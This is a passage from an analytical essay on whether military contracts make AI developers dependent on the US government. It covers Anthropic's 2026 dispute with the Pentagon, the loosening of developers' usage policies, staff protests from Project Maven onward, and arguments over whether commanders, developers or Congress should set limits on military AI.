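Secrecy also makes access more valuable. When an agency shows a draft only to invited companies, university researchers cannot point out its mistakes, and the government depends more on the companies to do so. Those companies have an interest in leaving some mistakes alone. The White House could reduce this problem without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the attendance lists, the number of models reviewed and the changes that companies requested.

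The table sorts the cases by the most likely cause of each outcome. On the public evidence, no gain on catastrophic risk depended on a military contract. However, OpenAI's contract did give the company a way to get a limit on military use after the public objected.

| Likeliest cause | Case | Subject | What happened | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract (a dispute over its terms) | NNSA stop-work orders, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The agency halted work with Anthropic | Whether the orders covered the classifier |
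| Capability of the model | NNSA tests and classifier, 2024–25 | Catastrophic risk | Anthropic added a nuclear safeguard | Readiness for classified work may have helped |
| Capability of the model | Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Institutes could test models before release | Biden's policy also drove the first American agreements |
| Capability of the model | Talks about Mythos, April 2026 | Both | Anthropic met senior White House officials | Lin had just suspended Trump's ban |
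| Capability of the model | Order on voluntary reviews, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk, mainly cyberattacks | The government invited developers to submit models | Political pressure for testing, and industry pressure against it |
| Public pressure | OpenAI's surveillance wording, March 2026 | Military use | The Pentagon accepted a clearer limit | The Pentagon needed a substitute for Claude |
| Public pressure | Accord and task force, autumn 2026 | Mostly general AI policy | Companies made voluntary promises, and Trump named a coordinating body | The hacking incidents may have worried officials directly |
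| Unknown | Pentagon working group | Both | The Pentagon planned a forum with developers | Whether it ever met |
| Unknown | Update of Directive 3000.09 | Military use | Trump ordered a new version | Whether it exists, and whether suppliers commented |

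## How contracts can bind a developer to the state

Critics of military contracts worry that the customer gains influence over the supplier. They start from the premise that a supplier comes to need the state's money, permission or goodwill, which makes the state hard to refuse. This dependence differs from agreement, because a developer that shares the Pentagon's aims will do what the Pentagon wants even if it could easily refuse. Dependence may not show until the Pentagon asks for something the developer dislikes.

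### When one organisation depends on another

The best-known account of dependence between organisations is resource dependence theory, which the American management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that every organisation needs resources it does not control, and that whoever controls those resources gains power over it. The amount of power depends on how important the resource is, how freely its controller can withhold it, and how hard it would be to get elsewhere.

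A resource's importance depends partly on quantity, such as the share of a company's sales that goes to one customer. Pfeffer and Salancik also considered whether the organisation could keep working without the resource. Electricity may be a tiny part of an office's budget, but the office cannot operate without it. A contract that pays little could therefore create dependence if it provides something else the developer needs to keep working.

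A customer has little power over a firm that can easily sell the same goods to others, even if that customer buys 40 per cent of the firm's output. Frontier developers can sell their models to almost anyone, so they can easily replace the Pentagon as a buyer, but not as a source of security clearances, which only the state can grant.

In a 1979 study, Salancik tested part of the theory on American defence contractors. The government was then pressing its contractors to provide opportunities for women, and Salancik examined how they responded to an inquiry about those opportunities. Contractors that depended more on government sales tended to be more responsive. This suggests that a customer can affect a supplier's conduct in matters unrelated to the product, though answering an inquiry is much easier than giving up a safety policy.

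A military contract could make a developer dependent on the state through revenue, people who work for both, secrets, or rules that the developer has rewritten to suit the state.

### Revenue

Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent all of it evenly. OpenAI's agreement had the same ceiling and, with its extension, lasts about as long. The table compares that yearly sum with each company's revenue. The figures for Anthropic come from its share prospectus, as summarised in Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives its revenue for the most recent quarter.

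| Developer and period | Revenue | Ceiling for the same period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585bn | $100m | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.242bn | $75m | 0.23% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn | $100m | 0.77% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10bn | $25m | 0.25% |

Even these small shares are too high, because both agreements began in the middle of 2025, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's in 2026, and a contract's ceiling is only the most that the Pentagon could pay. The $2.0 million that the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI by March 2026 is about what the company earned every 80 minutes in 2025. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure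 may leave out sales through partners such as Palantir, since the agency pays the partner.

The critics would be wrong about both companies if dependence came only from direct sales. They would have a better case against xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, told investors in its prospectus that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. SpaceX launches military satellites, so a dispute over how soldiers use Grok could endanger sales worth far more than Grok's.

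### Customers who follow the Pentagon

A small direct share of revenue can understate a developer's dependence on the Pentagon because other customers may copy the Pentagon or have to obey it. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. They averaged roughly $1.7 billion each, about 22 times the Pentagon contract's ceiling for the same months. If one of the five also sold to the military and dropped Claude to protect that business, Anthropic would lose much more revenue than it would from losing the Pentagon contract alone.

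Contractors took the risk seriously. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members might have to re-engineer what they sell to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury had dropped Claude within days of President Trump's order.

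The cloud companies matter even more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own customers, and all three have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic also rents computing power, including a commitment of about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the cloud companies had obeyed Secretary Hegseth's order to military contractors to the letter, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to run Claude for anyone. Computing power is critical to an AI developer in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, as electricity is to an office.

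The state's permission matters to a developer in a similar way. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the controls (Fortune, 2026). It has since warned investors that similar measures could follow (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also told them that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely the losses are, and the events behind them are better evidence.

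But most of this dependence does not come from having a military contract. Even if a developer has never sold anything to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department can control its exports and contractors can drop its model. In Anthropic's case, the contract added the dispute over its terms.

The trade associations also thought the punishment might drive companies away from the state, because technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. A company with as many private customers as Anthropic could reasonably decide that it isn't. That would leave the Pentagon with suppliers that need its business more and so are less likely to object to its terms.

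### People who work for both sides

Developers have hired or appointed many people with careers in national security. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board and the board's safety committee. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security whose members included a former acting secretary of defense, a former deputy director of the CIA and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

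Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists national security among the subjects in which the trustees are meant to have expertise. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, runs a Washington think tank on defence policy.

The Army went further on 13 June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their job was to advise the Army part-time on technology. OpenAI announced its $200 million agreement three days later.

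There is no public evidence that Weil had anything to do with the award, although the dates look bad. It came from the CDAO, a different part of the Pentagon, and such agreements take months to prepare. The more plausible worry is that an executive who has sworn an oath as an officer, and whose evenings on the Army's problems add up to several weeks a year, may come to see a request from the Army as a duty. He may also understand the Army better and know which requests it would drop if the company objected.

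Pfeffer and Salancik discussed the same ambiguity in company boards. A firm that depends on an outside body often gives someone from that body a board seat, which brings the firm information and support but also gives the outside body a say in the firm's decisions. The seat alone does not show which effect is stronger. A former general on a safety committee might press for fewer limits on military use, or might tell colleagues that a promise from the Pentagon is worthless without a written procedure.

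The best test so far went against the critics. Anthropic had a council of former officials, a trustee with a defence background and a Top Secret clearance. Six months after setting up the council, it refused the Pentagon's terms, and retired officers then supported it in court. But these people had left the government and had little to lose by disagreeing with it. OpenAI's engineers inside the military risk more, because one who annoys the command may lose the posting and with it the clearance the job requires.

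### Secrets that staff cannot share

People with access to classified information sign an agreement not to disclose it, which normally binds them for life. They may not share the information with colleagues, however senior, who lack the right clearance or a need to know it. This separates the people at a company who know how the military uses a model from those who decide what the next model will be like.

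Suppose a safety researcher with a clearance sees a model give a commander badly overconfident estimates of civilian casualties. The researcher can report it to the officials in charge and perhaps help fix that system. But the team that trains the next model works in an ordinary office, and most of its members have no clearance. If officials agree that it reveals nothing secret, the researcher could tell the team that the model is overconfident about uncertain numbers, but the team would have to look for the fault without the examples that showed it.

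OpenAI has promised to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances "in the loop" on its classified work, and expects them to help improve the systems over time. This is a real safeguard, and better than leaving the work entirely to the engineers who install the systems. But it also makes OpenAI dependent on the government in a new way, because if the Pentagon ended the work, the company's researchers would lose their only view of how its models behave on classified networks.

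Secrecy also makes it harder for the rest of the staff to hold their leaders to a promise. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* quoted Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works part-time at OpenAI, as saying that he and others would watch "how this deal shapes up in practice". But most of the work under the deal will happen on networks that uncleared employees cannot see. They would have to rely on cleared colleagues, who could say little more than whether things were going well.

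Some useful knowledge does get out, such as the risk indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Cleared employees who see something illegal can also report it to an inspector general or to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. These channels are much less help when a use of the model is legal but breaks a promise the company made to its staff or the public, which is what OpenAI's critics fear most.

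No case has become public in which secrecy stopped a developer's employee from raising a safety problem. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the same secrecy could keep such a case hidden. The argument for this route to dependence therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, whereas the routes through revenue and policy leave a public record.

### Changes in what developers allow

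Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four American developers that had restricted military work loosened their rules. The table lists the changes in order, along with the nearest known dealings with the military.

| Date | Developer | What changed | Nearest military dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Already helping a Pentagon research agency; Anduril 11 months later |
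| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" | Palantir deal five months later |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempted US defence users from Llama's ban on "military, warfare" and espionage uses | No sale; partnership with Anduril about seven months later |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build weapons | Pentagon cloud contract since 2022; CDAO award five months later |
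| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Allowed national security users to conduct offensive cyber operations | CDAO award in July 2025 |

OpenAI made its change without an announcement, and The Intercept noticed it two days later. The new policy still banned users from developing or using weapons. The company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. Anna Makanju, then its head of global affairs, said people had thought such useful work was forbidden under the old rule, which she called "essentially a blanket prohibition on military".

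This explanation is believable, because a ban on all military use would also cover harmless cyber defence, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception. Removing it also let the company seek new customers. Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models to government agencies through its own cloud, so OpenAI may have wanted to sell to those agencies directly. Nothing public suggests that an official demanded the change. It came more than a year before OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, under a president whose administration was pressing developers for more safeguards.

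Meta had no contract to protect, but it still had a strong reason to show that models anyone can download help national security. Three days before it opened Llama to defence users on 4 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an old version of the model for military use. Meta gives its model away, so it could hardly stop them, and it risked looking as if it had armed China while refusing its own country. Officials in Washington were also debating whether to restrict freely downloadable models, so Meta had reason to want the government's goodwill.

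Google's change was the most explicit. In 2018 it had promised not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On 4 February 2025 it deleted that promise, along with a promise not to build technology for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

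Since December 2022, while the promise was still in force, Google had been one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so the Pentagon evidently did not require Google to drop the promise before buying from it. By early 2025, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all become open to defence work, and a new president who disliked restrictions on AI had just taken office. Google would have been alone among its main competitors in keeping such a pledge. Competition seems the most likely reason Google dropped it, with the change of president contributing.

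A change of conviction probably played a part at all four companies. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and the rapid progress of Chinese AI gave executives the argument that democracies need the best AI. Many of them sincerely accepted it, but their belief is hard to separate from their commercial interest because the same argument gives democracies a reason to buy AI.

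In the first four cases, the company loosened its rules before it won the contracts that people now associate with the change. Those contracts therefore cannot have caused the change, though the hope of winning them could have. Comparing companies would help to settle whether it did, but no leading American developer kept a general ban on military use while resembling the others in most respects.

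Anthropic is the only well-documented example of a developer under pressure from a customer. Its June 2024 exceptions left the rest of its policy in place, including the rules on weapons and "malicious cyber operations". Less than two years later, its policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations. The two policies may differ partly in how they define terms, since the company might not consider an authorised American operation malicious. When the Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed this among the undisputed facts.

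That concession has attracted much less attention than the refusal that followed. It is better evidence for the critics than any of the 2024 and 2025 changes, because Anthropic made it at the customer's request and there is no sign that it would have done so otherwise. It is unclear whether the concession made anything less safe, because the public record does not list the abandoned restrictions. Anthropic may have thought them unimportant, or unnecessary for trained professionals.

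### Project Maven and the power of staff

Employees and private customers can hurt a developer that gives in to the state, just as the state can hurt one that refuses. The most famous example is the opposition within Google to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google was one of the suppliers. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which opened with their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

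On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Pichai published the principles containing the weapons pledge six days later. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

The staff succeeded partly because Google needed them more than it needed the Pentagon. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, when Google's parent company had yearly revenue of more than $130 billion. Engineers who understood machine learning were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Executives hoped for more from the Pentagon, and leaked internal emails mentioned $250 million a year, but what Google gave up was mostly future sales.

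Maven continued, and Palantir became its best-known supplier. The protest changed Google's conduct for almost seven years, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology. It also did not end Google's military work. Pichai had said from the start that the company would continue to work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

By 2024 Google's management was less willing to yield. In April it fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google did not end them, and nine months later it dropped the weapons pledge.

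### Staff and customers in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revived staff protest. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and 37 other AI company employees filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic. On 7 March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

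Customers reacted faster. OpenAI published details of its contract, and Sam Altman and colleagues answered questions in public. The Decoder attributed this to pressure from the users who had pushed Claude to the top of Apple's app rankings. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 per cent in one day.

These protests helped to bring about OpenAI's extra wording on surveillance, but OpenAI kept the contract, and Google's leaders accepted classified work by 1 May despite the letter. Unlike in 2018, several competitors were ready to take any contract a company gave up, so staff could no longer believe that a refusal would keep the technology out of the military's hands. The 2026 protesters also mostly asked for limits on military work, whereas those in 2018 wanted Google to stop doing it. A company can meet a demand for limits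 by adding a clause to its contract, but outsiders then have trouble telling whether the clause has any effect.

The boycott also seems to have faded. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, The Information reported. Its sales have since levelled off at an annual rate of about $50 billion, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Competition is a much more likely cause of this than a contract signed nine months earlier.

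Consumers may also have less power over a developer than the app rankings suggest. According to Sacra, subscriptions, including those that businesses buy, provided 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use provided the rest. Many of the largest accounts belong to companies, and some of these companies sell to the government. Customers can therefore push a developer both towards and away from the government at the same time, as they did when the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

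Staff are probably the stronger counterweight over time. A developer can replace lost subscribers, but it competes for a small number of researchers who could work anywhere. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its views on safety, and the company told the court that dropping its essential limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had signed, some of those people might have left. So a refusal that looks like independence from the state may partly reflect dependence on employees. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's view that an organisation always answers to somebody and has room to choose mainly when the groups it depends on want different things.

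### What Anthropic's refusal shows

Anthropic's refusal disproves the strongest version of the critics' argument, that any developer that accepts money and clearances from the state will end up obeying it. The company refused under threat of exclusion, even though it had a contract, a clearance and a special edition of its model to lose.

Anthropic had also kept publicly disagreeing with the administration about regulation while it was a supplier. Critics fear silence on this subject more than any change in a usage policy. In June 2025, a month before the company's Pentagon award, Amodei opposed a proposal in Congress, supported by the White House, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI safety. OpenAI took a position closer to the administration's and asked it in March 2025 to shield developers from state laws.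 But that was three months before OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, so the contract is not a good explanation for its position.

Anthropic's refusal was narrow. The company had already conceded most of its restrictions, and Amodei has repeatedly said that it objects to using fully autonomous weapons before the technology is reliable enough, but not in principle, as The Decoder noted. A developer with a deeper disagreement might have refused earlier or never become a supplier.

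Anthropic is also an unusual company. Its legal form requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose most of those directors. Anthropic had many commercial customers and almost no government revenue. According to resource dependence theory, this kind of supplier should find it easiest to refuse. Anthropic's example is therefore weak evidence about a supplier like SpaceX.

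A single refusal can be weak evidence of how tightly contracts bind developers to the state. The Pentagon was pressing four leading developers for the same terms, and in February one refused. If contracts bind developers tightly, so that each has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing such a demand, the probability that exactly one of the four refuses is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 29 per cent. If contracts bind them loosely and each has a 40 per cent chance, the probability is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³, or about 35 per cent. The outcome was therefore almost as likely under either assumption. These chances are invented, and the calculation treats the developers as deciding separately, when in reality they watch one another.

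The three that accepted are no easier to interpret, since they may have signed because they felt unable to refuse or because they thought the terms were reasonable. A count of public cases also misses any concessions that suppliers made quietly.

Conditions have also changed since February. When Anthropic refused, no one had seen the government use a supply-chain law against an American AI company. Every developer has now seen that, along with the chilled speech that Judge Lin described and the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon. Anthropic has also sought money from public investors, who may be less willing than its founders to lose money over a principle, although the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A second refusal, by a supplier that knew the consequences of the first, would be much better evidence of independence.

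## Who should set the limits on military AI

Even if a developer kept its independence and the Pentagon did what it asked, some people would object because nobody elected the developer. Their objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether somebody has the right to make a decision, so it would apply even if the decision were good. How strong the objection is depends on how the developer gets the Pentagon to agree.

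### Advice, refusal, conditions and vetoes

Suppose the Army wants to use a company's model to help pick targets. The company could advise officers that the model often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in the dark. It could refuse to sell the model, or sell it on the condition that the Army not use it for targeting at night. It could also hold a veto, so that officers planning a raid would need its approval.

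Both sides in the dispute over Claude accept that an AI developer may advise the government or refuse a contract. They disagree about developers setting conditions on a contract, and about whether Anthropic's conditions amounted to a veto. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), supported the government in court but did not object to developers giving advice or refusing contracts.

On 27 February, Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Amodei had written a day earlier that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought more than its usage limits.

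Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a veto. Anthropic wrote its two bans in advance and did not need to know about any particular operation to apply them. But a commander whose plan falls under one of the bans is blocked just as a veto would block him or her. The phone calls about exceptions that Emil Michael described make bans and vetoes harder to distinguish, because Anthropic's leaders would have been judging individual operations, which is what a veto means. A written list of exceptions for officers to apply themselves would have avoided this problem.

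A developer's condition on how its model is used also works more like a veto when the military has no other supplier. In February, Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, so banning its use for a task kept frontier AI out of that task. Once eight companies have agreements, the same ban mostly sends the work to a competitor.

### The case for the chain of command

The Pentagon and AFPI think that a supplier should take the contract as offered or leave it. Their argument has three premises:

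1. People whom voters can remove should decide how the country fights.
2. A limit on lawful military uses is a decision about how the country fights.
3. Voters cannot remove a company's executives.

Hegseth made the same point when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that a company that sells itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country may use its technology, and that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure".

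The best objection to AFPI's argument is that accountable officials had already accepted Anthropic's limits when they could have refused. Officials who accept a condition to get a better product are deciding on voters' behalf, as much as those who reject it. AFPI can rightly reply that new officials should not be bound by their predecessors' agreements. That justifies renegotiating or buying elsewhere, but it does not show that the supplier was wrong to offer its product on those terms.

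O'Neill's point about dependence holds despite this objection, because a military that has built its work around one product can't easily stop using it. But the remedy is a second supplier, which the Pentagon now has.

### The case for the maker

Anthropic refused on the grounds that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was out of date. Both grounds rest on the idea that people may decline to take part in something they believe is dangerous or wrong, and that they keep that right when they form a company. The government is free to buy from someone else, so the refusal doesn't deprive it of anything it was entitled to.

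Some of Anthropic's supporters argued that the limits are themselves a form of speech. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed by the free-speech group FIRE with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others, treats Claude's safeguards and usage policy as expressions of the company's values and its judgment about safety. On this view, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic change its opinion. The argument could apply too broadly, since a customer who orders software to a specification also dictates what it will do. Judge Lin did not have to decide whether the limits themselves are speech, because she based her ruling on what Anthropic had said about them.

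Doubt about Claude's reliability is a stronger ground for refusal than the view that the law is out of date. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it has real expertise on whether the model can tell a soldier from a farmer, but not on how much privacy Americans should have. If one developer may refuse a lawful use because it thinks the law is out of date, another may refuse to help defend an ally because it thinks the same of the treaty.

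Even expertise may not entitle a manufacturer to make the final decision. A helicopter manufacturer can publish a maximum safe wind speed, but a commander may still order a flight in stronger winds to rescue wounded soldiers, and will be responsible for the result. The Pentagon wanted to treat Anthropic's warnings about reliability the same way.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it was declining to take part, not making law for everyone else. This is convincing when other suppliers are available, but much less so when the developer has the only good model or when all the developers refuse together. A refusal is also most likely to change what the government does in those cases, so developers tend to have the most influence when it is hardest to justify.

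### The case for legislation

Civil liberties groups and Senator Warren want legislatures to set the limits on military AI. They argue that a private contract binds only one supplier, which may give in or lose the business. They do not trust the executive's promises either, because a later president can withdraw them.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that President Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The memorandum that Trump signed in June has no such framework. It tells agencies to respect civil liberties but gives little detail on how.

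Existing law also leaves gaps, most obviously for data that agencies buy. In a brief attached to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that intelligence agencies read constitutional protections narrowly and that the means of enforcing those protections are weak.

Support for legislation extends beyond the government's usual critics. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published with Horowitz, that authority to set these limits "belongs with Congress". He thought the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance left open who decides what is unlawful. He wanted Congress to put that ban into law, along with the revised rules on autonomous weapons once the Pentagon issues them.

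Congress could set the limits, but it often does nothing. The Defense Intelligence Agency's use of purchased location data has been public knowledge since January 2021. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. A defender of the chain of command could argue that Congress has therefore chosen to allow the practice, and that a developer should not overrule that choice.

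A bill that died without a vote is weak evidence of what Congress wants, although a developer can't claim to speak for Congress either. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported Anthropic because they thought the law inadequate. A private refusal can be defended as a temporary measure while legislators decide, provided that the developer accepts their decision. This defense fits Anthropic's objection to outdated law better than its objection about reliability, which a new statute would not resolve.

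### A government that calls an unlawful use lawful

Suppose a president orders the Pentagon to use a language model to identify everyone who attended protests against a war. Analysts use purchased phone-location records and public social media posts. Government lawyers conclude in a secret opinion that this is lawful because anyone could have bought the data. Suppose also that a court would disagree if it ever heard the case.

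The chain of command offers some protection because officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but few would call an order clearly unlawful if the government's own lawyers had approved it. Thayer accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", so presumably he would look to the courts. But the protesters would first have to persuade a court to hear their case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. In 2021 an appeals court ended a case against the National Security Agency because hearing it would have exposed state secrets.

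In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which officials had insisted was lawful. The ACLU could bring that case only because Edward Snowden had leaked an order covering its own phone company.

A flat ban in a supplier's contract has the advantage of applying regardless of the secret opinion. But the supplier has to find out about any breach, and Anthropic had no way to do that itself. The Pentagon could also have given the work to a supplier with looser terms.

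A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. It could explicitly cover purchased data, which would leave the lawyers less room for interpretation. They could still misread it, as they did the phone-records law, so its enforcement provisions would matter at least as much as the ban. Congress could require the Pentagon to report such projects to its committees, protect cleared employees who expose them, and let the people affected sue. A Pentagon contract with a developer can do little of this. These measures depend on the executive branch obeying the law, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, reported growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

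### A developer that makes a mistake in wartime

Suppose a developer runs its model for the military from its own cloud. A newspaper reports that the model chose a school as a target, and the developer cuts off the service that night. The report turns out to be wrong. Human analysts had chosen the target, and the model was helping to plan the evacuation of wounded soldiers, some of whom die because the cutoff delays the evacuation.

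This is the strongest case for the chain of command. Commanders would have known what the model was doing and been accountable for a decision to stop using it. The developer knew less and is not accountable to anyone the soldiers could vote for. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to prevent this kind of shutdown. But under a take-it-or-leave-it rule, the same developer could still decline its next contract for an equally mistaken reason, so the Pentagon would need a backup anyway.

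A developer's right to refuse certain uses of its AI does not imply a right to stop every use without notice. Anthropic recognised this when it offered to keep Claude available while the Pentagon changed suppliers. A developer could accept a duty to continue the service for, say, six months, with its conditions on use still in force.

A mistaken condition is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer bars its model from steering interceptors because it thinks the model is unreliable, but later tests show that the model would have stopped missiles that got through. A notice period would not have helped. An agreed test might have helped if the contract had lifted the ban once the model passed. This could work for limits based on reliability, but no test can show whether a kind of surveillance is acceptable.

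Congress could require both notice and continued service. Because legislators couldn't settle an overnight dispute themselves, Congress could also set up a small panel with security clearances to settle disputes within days. It would also have to prevent the government from using the emergency rule against a developer whose objection was sound. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already gives the executive considerable power of this kind.

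### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on military AI, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, which almost always passes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists three duties concerning Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the fiscal 2026 act, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and include an unclassified explanation.

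Congress should therefore hear about it if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waives the directive. But these duties don't forbid anything. The same act set up a committee of senior officials to plan for very advanced AI, without giving it staff or a budget. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed.

On 6 July Warren sent Hegseth a letter with ten questions and a deadline of 20 July. She asked how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of AI-generated targets, whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, and whether its contracts permit "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She also asked whether any of the eight suppliers had been offered narrower terms that Anthropic was refused. The answer would help show whether the Pentagon objected to limits in general or to Anthropic in particular. But Warren, as a single senator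 in the minority party, could not compel the Pentagon to reply.

Several bills followed the dispute. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would generally ban fully autonomous weapons but allow semi-autonomous systems for missile defence, the use Michael and Amodei had quarrelled over. It would also require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, and notify Congress.

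The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a milder text. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on 10 June, largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or shut them down, and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses. AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would prohibit.

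The draft calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in Directive 3000.09, and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Slotkin's office, which claims some of the credit, says this ensures that a human has "ultimate decision authority" when such weapons fire. That description seems too generous, because a commander can be responsible for a minefield without deciding when each mine explodes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, had asked the committees for wording closer to Slotkin's description, giving members of the armed forces final authority over the use of these weapons.

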